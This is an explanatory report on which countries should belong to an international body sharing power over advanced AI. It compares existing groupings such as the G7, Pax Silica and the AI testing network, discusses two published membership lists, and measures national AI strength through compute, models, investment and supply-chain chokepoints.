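# Which countries should belong to an international body that shares power over advanced AI

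## What a power-sharing body for advanced AI would be

A power-sharing body for advanced AI would be an organisation in which several governments hold binding influence over how companies and states build, limit or use the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which many writers call frontier AI. No such body exists as of December 2026. Governments discuss AI in a growing number of forums and have signed many declarations, but none of these lets a group of states overrule the United States or China on what an AI developer may do.

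UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever have called for an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, *Network architecture for global AI policy*, 2025).

Two parties currently hold most of the power over an advanced AI system: the company that trains it, and the government with jurisdiction over the company and its data centres. Other governments can regulate what companies sell in their own markets, as the European Union does through its AI Act, but they cannot stop a training run abroad. Under a power-sharing arrangement, a government that could otherwise act alone would accept that others may refuse, delay or amend its decision. If the member with the strongest AI industry can go ahead after the others decide against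 it, the body is only consultative, though its members may still share information.

Political scientists define multilateralism as coordination among three or more states under general rules. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) takes this definition from the scholar John Ruggie and reports that states' international commitments on AI up to mid-2025 are largely soft law, meaning promises that no court or council can enforce. Companies and civil-society groups take part in many of these processes, but governments still have the decisive say in setting the agenda, negotiating the text and carrying it out, so arguments about who belongs are mostly about countries.

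### Talking, setting standards, forbidding and building

Proposals differ widely in what the organisation would do. In a 2023 survey described by Natorski, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos sorted 47 proposals for AI institutions by function. The functions include building scientific and political consensus, coordinating regulation, enforcing restrictions, responding to emergencies, conducting joint research and distributing benefits. For the question of membership, it is enough to distinguish four kinds of body: those that hold discussions, those that set standards, those that impose bans and those that build AI.

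A discussion body gives governments a regular place to compare views and, if they agree, publish a joint text. One example is the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026 and is open to all 193 UN members. Such a body can still influence governments by giving them a shared account of the facts, though its experts may be wary of going further. The co-chairs of the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

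A standards body sets common methods, such as how to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, or what a developer should report after an accident. A standard gains force when others adopt it, for example when a parliament copies it into law or a government requires it of suppliers, so the countries that draft it can shape rules elsewhere without any power to enforce them. A treaty goes further by binding the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, adopted a binding convention on AI in 2024, but each state that ratifies it applies it through its own laws.

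A body that can forbid activities also needs procedures for inspection and enforcement. The IAEA follows the usual sequence: states declare their nuclear material, inspectors check the declarations, and a board of governments judges whether a state has broken its obligations. The board can then report the matter to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. An AI body might require developers to declare any training run above a set amount of compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI), send inspectors to the data centres, and let a council order a halt. Members would have to enforce the order, perhaps by cutting off the supply of chips. The comparison with nuclear energy is limited because, as Kerry and colleagues point out, nuclear energy never became a broad general-purpose technology, whereas the same AI model can help to discover drugs or to design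 a bioweapon. Inspectors would be supervising a technology that members also want to spread through their economies.

A body that builds AI would pool money, chips and researchers in a joint laboratory. Advocates often cite CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and govern together. Members of an AI laboratory would have to decide which systems to train, who may use them and who holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the system, so control over the weights would be a large part of the power that members shared. Some designs combine the last two kinds of body, with a joint laboratory doing work that the members forbid everyone else to do.

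### Belonging, sitting on the council and blocking

Most disputes about membership are also about how much power each member gets. In the United Nations, for example, all 193 members can vote in the General Assembly, but its resolutions are mostly recommendations. Only 15 sit on the Security Council, which can make decisions that every UN member must carry out. The council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto a substantive resolution by voting against it. A country can belong to the UN for decades without ever holding a council seat or having any prospect of a veto.

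An AI body with real authority would probably need a council too, a small group of members that makes decisions between meetings of the full membership, because it could not wait for an annual assembly to respond to an inspector's warning about a training run. A state with no realistic chance of joining the council would receive reports and vote on the budget but have no part in the urgent decisions.

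Members can also block decisions without a formal veto. Under consensus, a proposal passes only if no member objects, so even the smallest member can block it. Under a two-thirds rule, any group with slightly more than a third of the votes can block a proposal if its members vote together. A state may also block a decision in practice by refusing to carry it out. A ruling to close American data centres or withhold Dutch chipmaking machines will fail if the government concerned refuses to cooperate, whatever the vote was.

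### The G7 and the G20

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union takes part in its meetings but does not count as one of the seven and never holds the presidency, which rotates among the countries each year. The group has no founding treaty, no permanent secretariat and no written admission rule. Canada, for instance, joined in 1976, a year after the first summit, because the American host invited it. Leaders decide by consensus, and their statements are political commitments.

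The presidency chooses guests and shapes the agenda, which gives it considerable influence for one year. Tanner and colleagues report that when France hosted the 2026 summit at Évian, it brought in India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partner countries. It also invited executives from AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to a working lunch with the leaders. None of these guests could block a text. The summit also showed that members can treat the group's own commitments lightly. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary framework for AI developers, although the group had updated the framework's reporting scheme only a month before.

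The G20 has 21 members. Nineteen are countries: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other two are the European Union and the African Union, which joined in 2023. Like the G7, the G20 works by consensus under a rotating presidency, with no treaty, permanent secretariat or written admission rule. Because it is so informal, even established members can be excluded. The United States, the 2026 host, announced that it would not invite South Africa. Unlike the G7, the G20 includes both the United States and China. Any member of either group can block a joint text, but these texts are not binding.

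### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led grouping that deals with the supply chains behind AI: minerals, energy, chips, factories and data centres. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 with a declaration that Singapore's digital ministry describes as non-binding (MDDI, 2025). In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories recognise a reliable supply chain as indispensable to their shared economic security. The grouping does not limit what AI companies may train or release.

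Seven countries signed Pax Silica at the start: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By May 2026 Finland, India, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates had joined, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. Tanner and colleagues list ten more after a June summit: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Italy signed on 31 July, according to Formiche's *Pax Silica, ecco la dichiarazione firmata da Usa e Italia* (2026). That makes 25, which matches the August count in ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Some lists also include Paraguay and Portugal. Lithuania announced in September that it planned to join, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026).

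Nobody has published a clear test for admission. CEPA, a Washington think tank, complained early on that the criteria were unclear and the commitments vague. American officials' reasons for particular invitations are more informative. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, said that Norway's critical minerals and its sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, were important (Banjo, 2026, *US to announce Norway's inclusion in Pax Silica group*). In an interview carried in Prokerala's *AI security* (2026), he said more generally that the coalition would expand "in a way that we think makes sense for the group".

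Countries can take part in Pax Silica without being full members. Estonia became an observer in June, according to the Estonian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. A wider group of 35 countries, including the United States, signed a statement on AI opportunity. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes a hub-and-spoke structure in which partners sign a common declaration and then make individual agreements with Washington. Bean thinks this flexibility is useful because the United States can draw on each partner's particular strength. It also means that partners deal mainly with the United States and have no council in which they could outvote it.

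An inner group may now be forming. On 15 November 2026 ten governments endorsed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, at what the organisers called a Founders Retreat. They were the seven original signatories and the next three to join, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that they proposed five working groups, on subjects including supply chains and technology security, but left open how they would carry out their commitments. If those groups come to draft policy for the other members, the ten will hold something close to council seats, which Germany and the European Union will have missed by a few months. In China, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) attacked the ten as an "exclusive small circle". Beijing is building its own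 group, the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July.

### The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science

This network links the government offices that test advanced AI. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. Its ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises so that they can interpret each other's results.

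The network has no right to examine anyone's models. Access depends on what each national institute can arrange with developers. Tanner and colleagues report that the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. Membership of the network does not entitle the other nine members to what the American institute learns.

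The table sets these four groupings beside the IAEA and the Security Council, which show what stronger powers look like.

| Body | Members | Entry test | Decision rule | Binding power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven countries; the EU takes part | None in writing; existing members agree | Consensus | None |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | None in writing; existing members agree | Consensus | None |
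| Pax Silica | 25 signatories by August 2026, plus observers | US invitation; no clear public criteria | No voting rule; each government chooses what to sign | None |
| International Network | Ten at launch: nine countries and the EU | In practice, a government office that works on AI testing | Agreement among members | None |
| IAEA | About 180 states | Approval by the full membership, on the board's recommendation | Majority on a 35-seat board; two thirds for some matters | Inspects under agreements with states; reports breaches to the Security Council |
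| UN Security Council | 15 states | Five permanent; the General Assembly elects ten for two-year terms | Nine votes, with no permanent member against | Can bind all UN members |

### Why the question presses in late 2026

A few companies in two countries make the strongest AI systems. The UN scientific panel reported in July 2026 that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), many governments therefore depend on technology they neither develop nor fully control, and must choose between closed American systems and Chinese models that anyone can download. The paper adds that the UN's dialogue cannot impose binding constraints on either country.

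A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give American federal agencies access to certain models up to 30 days before release. Most other governments have no comparable arrangement.

The remedy need not be a single new organisation. Kerry and colleagues argued in February 2025 that central control was premature because AI was changing too quickly and in too many directions. They thought a loose network of overlapping bodies would adapt better and survive the failure of any one part. They also expected the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies, since wider groups have less common ground. But they conceded that limits on military AI would make no progress without agreement between the United States and China.

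Their case is strongest against an organisation responsible for AI policy in general. It is weaker against a body with one narrow task, such as checking the largest training runs, because few companies can carry out such runs and fewer governments host them. The objection about speed is harder to answer. The UN panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, so a council that met twice a year could find systems about twice as capable on that measure at each meeting.

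## Decide what the body is for before choosing its members

Which countries an AI body needs as members depends on what the body does. A joint laboratory could train a model without Kenya, which has no company at the frontier of AI, but a programme to bring AI to Kenyan clinics would struggle without the Kenyan government. One way to choose members is to consider each task the body might have and ask which countries it would fail without. Most proposals involve at least one of four tasks: building AI jointly, limiting dangerous development, setting and checking standards, and sharing the benefits.

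### What makes cooperation hard

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal set out a theory of how an institution's membership depends on the problem that states are trying to solve. They assume that states design institutions deliberately, in pursuit of their own interests, and stay in them only while they benefit from membership. From this they draw a series of conjectures, three of which concern membership. They then compare the conjectures with eight case studies, on subjects ranging from river pollution to the treatment of prisoners of war.

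| What makes cooperation hard | Membership the theory expects | Reasoning | Result of the case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement: members can gain by cheating | Small | Large groups find cheating harder to deter, and a club can keep its benefits for those who pay their share | All three relevant cases went against it, two with qualifications |
| Uncertainty about what other states want | Small, with costly entry conditions | Only a state that means to cooperate will bear the cost of getting in | Both relevant cases supported it |
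| Distribution: members disagree over who gets what | Large | More members allow more trade-offs, and each worries less about how one rival fares | All three relevant cases supported it, one weakly |

The result on enforcement contradicted the prediction that states would use membership to shut out cheaters. States rarely expel one another, and shutting out the offender can defeat the purpose of the agreement. If German factories dump chemicals in the Ruhr and the Dutch suffer downstream, an agreement without Germany leaves the river as dirty as before. The result rests on only three cases, but the logic of the river example also applies to AI.

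### Building AI jointly

A joint project fails if its members cannot supply enough chips, money and skilled people. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) estimated that a training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of top-end chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Few governments could pay for that alone.

Money cannot always make up for a missing supplier. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the goods that the world's nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. A single firm can make a mid-sized country indispensable. The United States is indispensable because it has most of the leading developers and most of the computing power.

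The members also have to trust one another with the model weights, so the project has good reason to keep out a state whose intentions are unclear. The theory's case for a small group with a demanding entry test seems right here, because the laboratory can do its work while most of the world stays outside. Belfield's plan for a partnership between the United States and its allies starts small. The partners would run a pilot project, expand it if it went well and bring in other projects. They would seek agreements with adversaries only at the end.

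### Limiting dangerous development

A ban on training AI systems above some level of capability fails if one state that could train them stays out. The members would hold back while the outsider caught up or overtook them, and they would probably soon abandon the ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, therefore starts with the United States and China, though it otherwise keeps the number of parties low.

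The group of capable states will change. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a system that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in four years, which many more governments and companies could afford. A ban at a fixed level of capability would need either a steady supply of new members or control over the chips that newcomers would use, so countries that make chips or chipmaking machines matter to such a ban even if they train no frontier models.

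A capable state that does not want to join will need an incentive. In one of the rational-design case studies, Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach found that polluting states block or avoid agreements that rely on sanctions, because they expect to be the targets. Downstream states may do better to pay the polluters to stop. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers peaceful nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons.

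Belfield proposes an AI version, a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The incentive would be strong for a country that buys all its chips from members, but weak for one that can make its own or buy them outside the agreement.

### Setting and checking standards

Some standards need little enforcement. If most countries use the same format for reporting AI accidents, no country gains by using a different one, and every new participant makes the format more useful. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* gives technical standards as a case in which cheating is not an issue and membership tends to be wide. AI standards fit this pattern so far. According to Kerry and colleagues, the joint AI committee of two large standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, has members from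 59 countries, which is more than belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

Safety standards are harder because developers can gain by ignoring them. A developer that skips two months of testing can release its model two months sooner, and its government may choose to overlook this. Checking compliance is therefore closer to imposing a limit than to agreeing on a format. It fails if the governments that host the leading developers stay out, because a safety test is of little use if no frontier company takes it, however many countries endorse it.

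Wide membership also slows the work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that a small group of states with frontier AI may have to deal with urgent risks first, but warns that a club of aligned countries may find it harder to enlist others later.

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, largely overcame this difficulty. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), private banks tend to reduce their dealings with countries on its blacklist, which gives governments outside the club a reason to follow its standards. An AI club could copy this method only if its members controlled something outsiders wanted, such as cloud computing or access to a large market.

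### Sharing the benefits

A programme to spread the benefits of AI needs the states and companies that control models and computing power, because they hold what would be shared. It also needs the recipients, because without them it is likely to offer the wrong things, or things that people cannot use. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* stresses that the obstacles go well beyond access to a model and include poor education, poor infrastructure and a lack of local firms that could build on it.

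One model the Carnegie Endowment considers is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which funds plans that countries themselves submit. Kerry and colleagues generally think small groups are more agile, but they say a handful of players is too few for this task.

This is mainly a distribution problem, so the theory predicts a large membership. But a model that helps a hospital may also help a weapons programme. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that a body distributing advanced AI might have to exclude states likely to use it for non-peaceful ends, or require members to accept safety rules first. The Carnegie Endowment warns that strict conditions could push countries towards China as an alternative supplier. It also points out that a country can receive AI without having any say in how others govern the technology.

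Existing bodies differ along these lines. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded fifteen AI initiatives by how they admit members and what they emphasise. Initiatives that select members by shared values, such as the G7's Hiroshima process, put most weight on rights and safety, while those open to any state put more weight on development. The researchers, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, see this as a choice between cohesion and breadth. A club of like-minded states can write firmer rules than an open body, which has to settle for thinner common principles.

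The link between open membership and a development agenda is weaker than that summary suggests. BRICS is a closed club, yet its statement on AI scores as high on the sovereignty-and-development side as China's plan for WAICO. The scoring also counts an emphasis on "openness" towards that side, so the scoring itself may produce part of the link.

### Two published lists

Two proposals name the countries they would admit. Their lists differ partly because the bodies would do different things.

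In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the international satellite organisation.

The body MacAskill proposes would have nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand qualify because they already have arrangements for sharing secrets through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany qualify because advanced chip production depends on them. MacAskill keeps the group small because he expects a small group to agree faster. He also wants the other democracies to form a coalition before they approach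 the United States, which would give them more bargaining power.

MacAskill concedes that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to stop a single country from making all the decisions. He calls the proposal a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) plans for a much lighter institution, the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The paper's thirty authors include Snidal, one of the three people who devised the rational-design theory. It proposes a core track to negotiate the governance of advanced AI and a broader track to discuss how AI can serve the public interest.

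They suggested choosing the core participants based on each country's AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, concentration of experts and regulation, and named sixteen possible participants using these criteria. The sixteen include eight of MacAskill's nine founders.

| On both lists | Only among MacAskill's nine | Only among the sixteen for the summits |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | New Zealand | China, European Union, France, India, Italy, Singapore, Spain, United Arab Emirates |

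New Zealand is on MacAskill's list because its partners trust it with intelligence, and that trust matters for a laboratory that must protect its model weights. A summit has no weights to protect, so it can admit rival countries, and it must include them for its agreements to cover most frontier developers.

The summit criteria have no cut-offs, which makes some of the choices hard to follow. The list includes Spain but not Israel or Switzerland, which both attended the 2023 Bletchley summit. It also includes no African or Latin American state, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda attended too. These countries could still join the broader track, but the core participants would choose the hosts and sit on the committee that runs the series. Leaving these countries out of the core group might do little harm to a negotiation about the largest training runs, but it would be hard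 to justify if that group began to decide how to share AI's benefits.

MacAskill's list has a similar weakness, because his project would do more than build AGI. Members would agree not to carry out very large training runs without the project's approval. Non-members that accepted the same restraint would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. Nine countries may be enough to build AGI, but the limit on training runs would hold only if capable states that had no part in writing it decided the offer was good enough.

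### One body or several

If each task needs different members, a single organisation may be a mistake. The Carnegie Endowment expects what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions in which none has authority over the rest. Climate policy works this way, with separate treaties, scientific panels, funds and groups of large emitters. Governments could then choose members separately for each task. For example, the UN could agree on minimum standards for everyone, while a smaller group of democracies adopted stricter ones and later invited others to join. Much of this could begin without a treaty, which might take years to negotiate and ratify.

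Kerry and colleagues prefer a network for similar reasons and point to what small groups have already started. A G7 study that Japan proposed in 2016 led to AI principles that the OECD adopted in 2019, and 44 countries eventually took them up. Kerry and colleagues accept that some efforts will duplicate others, and regard this as a series of natural experiments in which some initiatives will do better than expected and others will fail.

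This is good evidence that principles can spread through a network, but not that a network could stop a training run. If inspectors found an undeclared run in a large data centre, the national testing institutes could assess the danger and the G7 could issue a statement, but neither could give the host government an order that it had agreed in advance to obey. The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges that a regime complex lacks an authoritative institution, that this can leave gaps, and that dissatisfied states can turn to another forum.

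The rational-design research gives some support to this objection. It predicted that states would centralise more of the work when cheating is tempting or hard to see, and most of the relevant case studies supported that prediction. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* gives an example from trade. The World Intellectual Property Organization was the obvious place to deal with patents, but the countries that produce most of them moved the issue to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which offered better enforcement. Decisions can also be centralised without centralising enforcement. In a WTO dispute, a panel decides whether a state has broken the rules, and the injured party then retaliates itself, within set limits.

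Governments could therefore have several bodies and still take binding decisions, provided it was clear which body was responsible for each decision. Belfield's design divides responsibility in roughly this way. National regulators would oversee companies, an international agency would check the regulators, the chip agreement would deny imports to countries that failed the check, and the joint project would remain separate. A country could belong to the agency and buy chips without gaining access to the project's model weights. Belfield thinks these institutions may take years or decades to build. The design also depends on frontier AI continuing to need vast numbers of chips, and Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced that need.

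## Measure which countries lead in AI

The proposal for the AI summits used AI capability as one criterion for its sixteen core participants, but it gave no cut-offs. A real membership list would need them, because many countries do well in some ranking. India came third in Stanford University's index of national AI strength in 2025, according to Outlook Business's *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Neither fact shows that these countries could start or stop a frontier training run.

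Anyone who calls a country a dominant player should give the measure, the date and the reason for crediting the activity to that country. A country is dominant for a given task if the body would fail at that task without it. A limit on training runs would fail without the United States but not without Switzerland, though a scientific panel might be weaker without Swiss researchers.

### Compute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates where AI chips end up from customs records and production data. Customs records are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processors to memory. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American lead is growing, and in the first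 half of 2026 the United States took 78% of new compute, as 何 reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026).

A country's measured share of AI capacity depends heavily on the unit used. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because more of its chips are weaker models. An earlier estimate, in the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), gave the United States about 75% of capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The UN scientific panel's figures for the 500 largest AI supercomputers are similar. However, supercomputer databases rely on what owners disclose. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only an estimated 10–20% of world performance, although it judged the distribution between countries to be broadly right. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in such data as a lower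 bound.

Customs data have gaps too. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, as Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the central estimate is right, a count that missed smuggled chips would leave out roughly a third of all the compute in China. The estimate excludes foreign data centres that Chinese customers use over the internet, a practice that American export rules generally allow.

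Even a perfect count of a country's chips would not measure its frontier AI capability. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI laboratories, though their share may rise sharply within a few years. A chip count therefore overstates the position of a country that uses most of its chips for tasks such as shopping recommendations.

Counting data centres is even less useful. The United States has 45% of the world's data centres, according to an Allianz Trade study described in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*, but its share of AI compute is much higher. The largest sites are a better guide. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that more than 60 very large AI data centres were running or under construction in July 2026, and that China had three of the top 60. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger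 in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the biggest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Leading models and the time behind them

The most direct evidence that a country can build advanced AI is that a developer there has done so. Which countries qualify depends on how advanced a model must be to count. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) includes models trained with more than 10²³ computing operations. Training such a model can cost as little as a few hundred thousand dollars. A California law sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times higher.

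*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the California line to decide which places host a frontier developer. It treats the United States and China as the two countries where companies develop frontier models. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere train and release general-purpose models, but both fell below the line on estimates from July 2026. The United States and China also account for nearly all the training compute used for frontier models, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg that uses Epoch AI's database.

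Counting models doesn't measure how good they are, so analysts also estimate how many months a developer is behind. They usually find when a leading model first reached the trailing model's score. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the strongest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), found a gap about twice as long.

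The two estimates differ mainly because they measure different abilities. Raschka used Artificial Analysis benchmark scores, which cover general performance, while Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity. A model can catch up in mathematics or everyday coding and still be worse at breaking into a computer network. The estimates were also made seven weeks apart, and a single strong release can quickly shorten a gap. The longer estimate is more relevant for a body worried about AI-assisted hacking, but it would be a poor guide to Chinese AI as a whole.

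Neither number measures the gap between countries. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind, so the United States trails China on this measure. That is because the strongest American developers keep their weights private. Raschka's comparison also leaves out unreleased models, so the gap to the best system inside a laboratory could be larger.

If the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles at the rate the UN panel found, even a three-month lead means agents can complete tasks about 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. A lead of six to seven months means tasks about 1.8 to 3.4 times as long. China lags only briefly despite its small share of compute, so compute alone can be a misleading measure of which countries are capable.

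### Money, researchers and electricity

Private investors put about $286 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The ratio of 23 to one exaggerates the American lead because the figures leave out much of China's state funding. Private investment figures also tend to count only money from outside investors, so they miss what Google or Microsoft spends on its own data centres. Epoch AI puts capital expenditure on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. The gap in revenue is wide, but much narrower than the gap in private investment. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

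The order reverses for research output. China leads in the number of AI papers, share of citations and patents granted, according to Stanford HAI. These measures reflect scientific depth and are probably some indication of future capability. But they leave out work that companies keep secret, which may be the most valuable work at the frontier, and some of the patents they count may be worthless.

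Talent is more widely spread. Most of the world's top AI researchers are outside the United States and China, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, which argues for a joint project among those other countries. But Britain can count researchers at Google DeepMind's London headquarters in its talent figures even though the models they build belong to Google, an American company.

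China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, but it is currently shorter of good chips than of power. Total generation limits smaller countries more. Belfield's estimate of five gigawatts for a training run in 2030 is about 1% of average American output and more than a third of average Dutch output. National totals do not show how quickly a company can get a grid connection, what it will pay or whether it can build its own power station. Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project would put half of the data centres in the United States, partly because electricity is generally cheaper and its supply easier to expand there than in the other likely founding countries.

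### Control of a chokepoint

Some countries owe their power over AI to a supply-chain chokepoint, a step in making AI chips that one or a few countries control. Three such steps matter most. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the leading AI processors. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, with Micron of the United States, dominate high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that feed data to the processor. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's advanced wafers and packaging as the critical components of AI chips.

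Supply chokepoints can be a better guide to which countries will lead in AI than a count of installed chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1% by 2028. Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

American export controls cover chips that other countries make with American inputs and technology, so the American government can restrict sales by factories outside its borders (C4ADS, 2026). However, C4ADS found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching Chinese users, including universities.

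Stopping a sale prevents a rival from expanding but does little about the chips it already has. Chokepoint countries also depend on one another. A Dutch lithography machine contains German mirrors and American parts, so the Netherlands could not easily act against the wishes of its suppliers.

The list of chokepoints depends on how finely one divides the supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides it into 137 elements, from helium to chip design, and records which of 47 countries and territories take part in each. The United States and China hold several positions in most or all of the chain's 14 layers. Most European countries are strong in a few layers, while Japan is present in many but has fewer positions in each. These counts measure breadth rather than control. A country that takes part in one element may have more control than a country that takes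 part in ten, if others could easily replace the second country but not the first.

Official strategies are a poor guide to the AI resources a country has. Liu and Turobov reviewed 117 policy documents and found that four elements, including state subsidies and standards bodies, accounted for about a third of all references, while a third of the elements were never mentioned. India's policies, for example, name eight elements related to talent, but this shows only what its government pays attention to.

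### The figures side by side

| Measure and date | What it counts | United States | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, 2022 to 2026 | Computing power of AI chips, by the country where they end up | 72% | About 10% | About 18% together |
| Frontier developers, July 2026 | Home of a developer that has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Yes | None in the twenty middle powers that Schwab and colleagues studied |
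| Time behind, December 2026 | Lag of the best open-weight model behind the best public closed models | About six months; American closed models lead overall | About three months | No figure |
| Time behind in cybersecurity, October 2026 | Lag of open-weight models on hacking skills | Closed models lead | Six to seven months | No figure |
| Private investment, 2025 | Private money put into AI; omits much state funding | About $286 billion | $12.4 billion | No figure |
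| Research, 2026 report | Papers, citations and patents; researchers per head | Behind China on all three output measures | First on papers, citations and patents | Switzerland and Singapore lead per head |
| Electricity, 2024 | Total generation | Less than half of China's | Largest in the world | Varies widely |
| Chokepoints, 2026 | Supply of top lithography machines, AI processors or high-bandwidth memory | One of three main memory makers | No leading supplier | Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea |
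| Composite index, November 2025 | 42 indicators combined into one score | 78.60 | 36.95 | India third with 21.59 |

### Why a composite index can mislead

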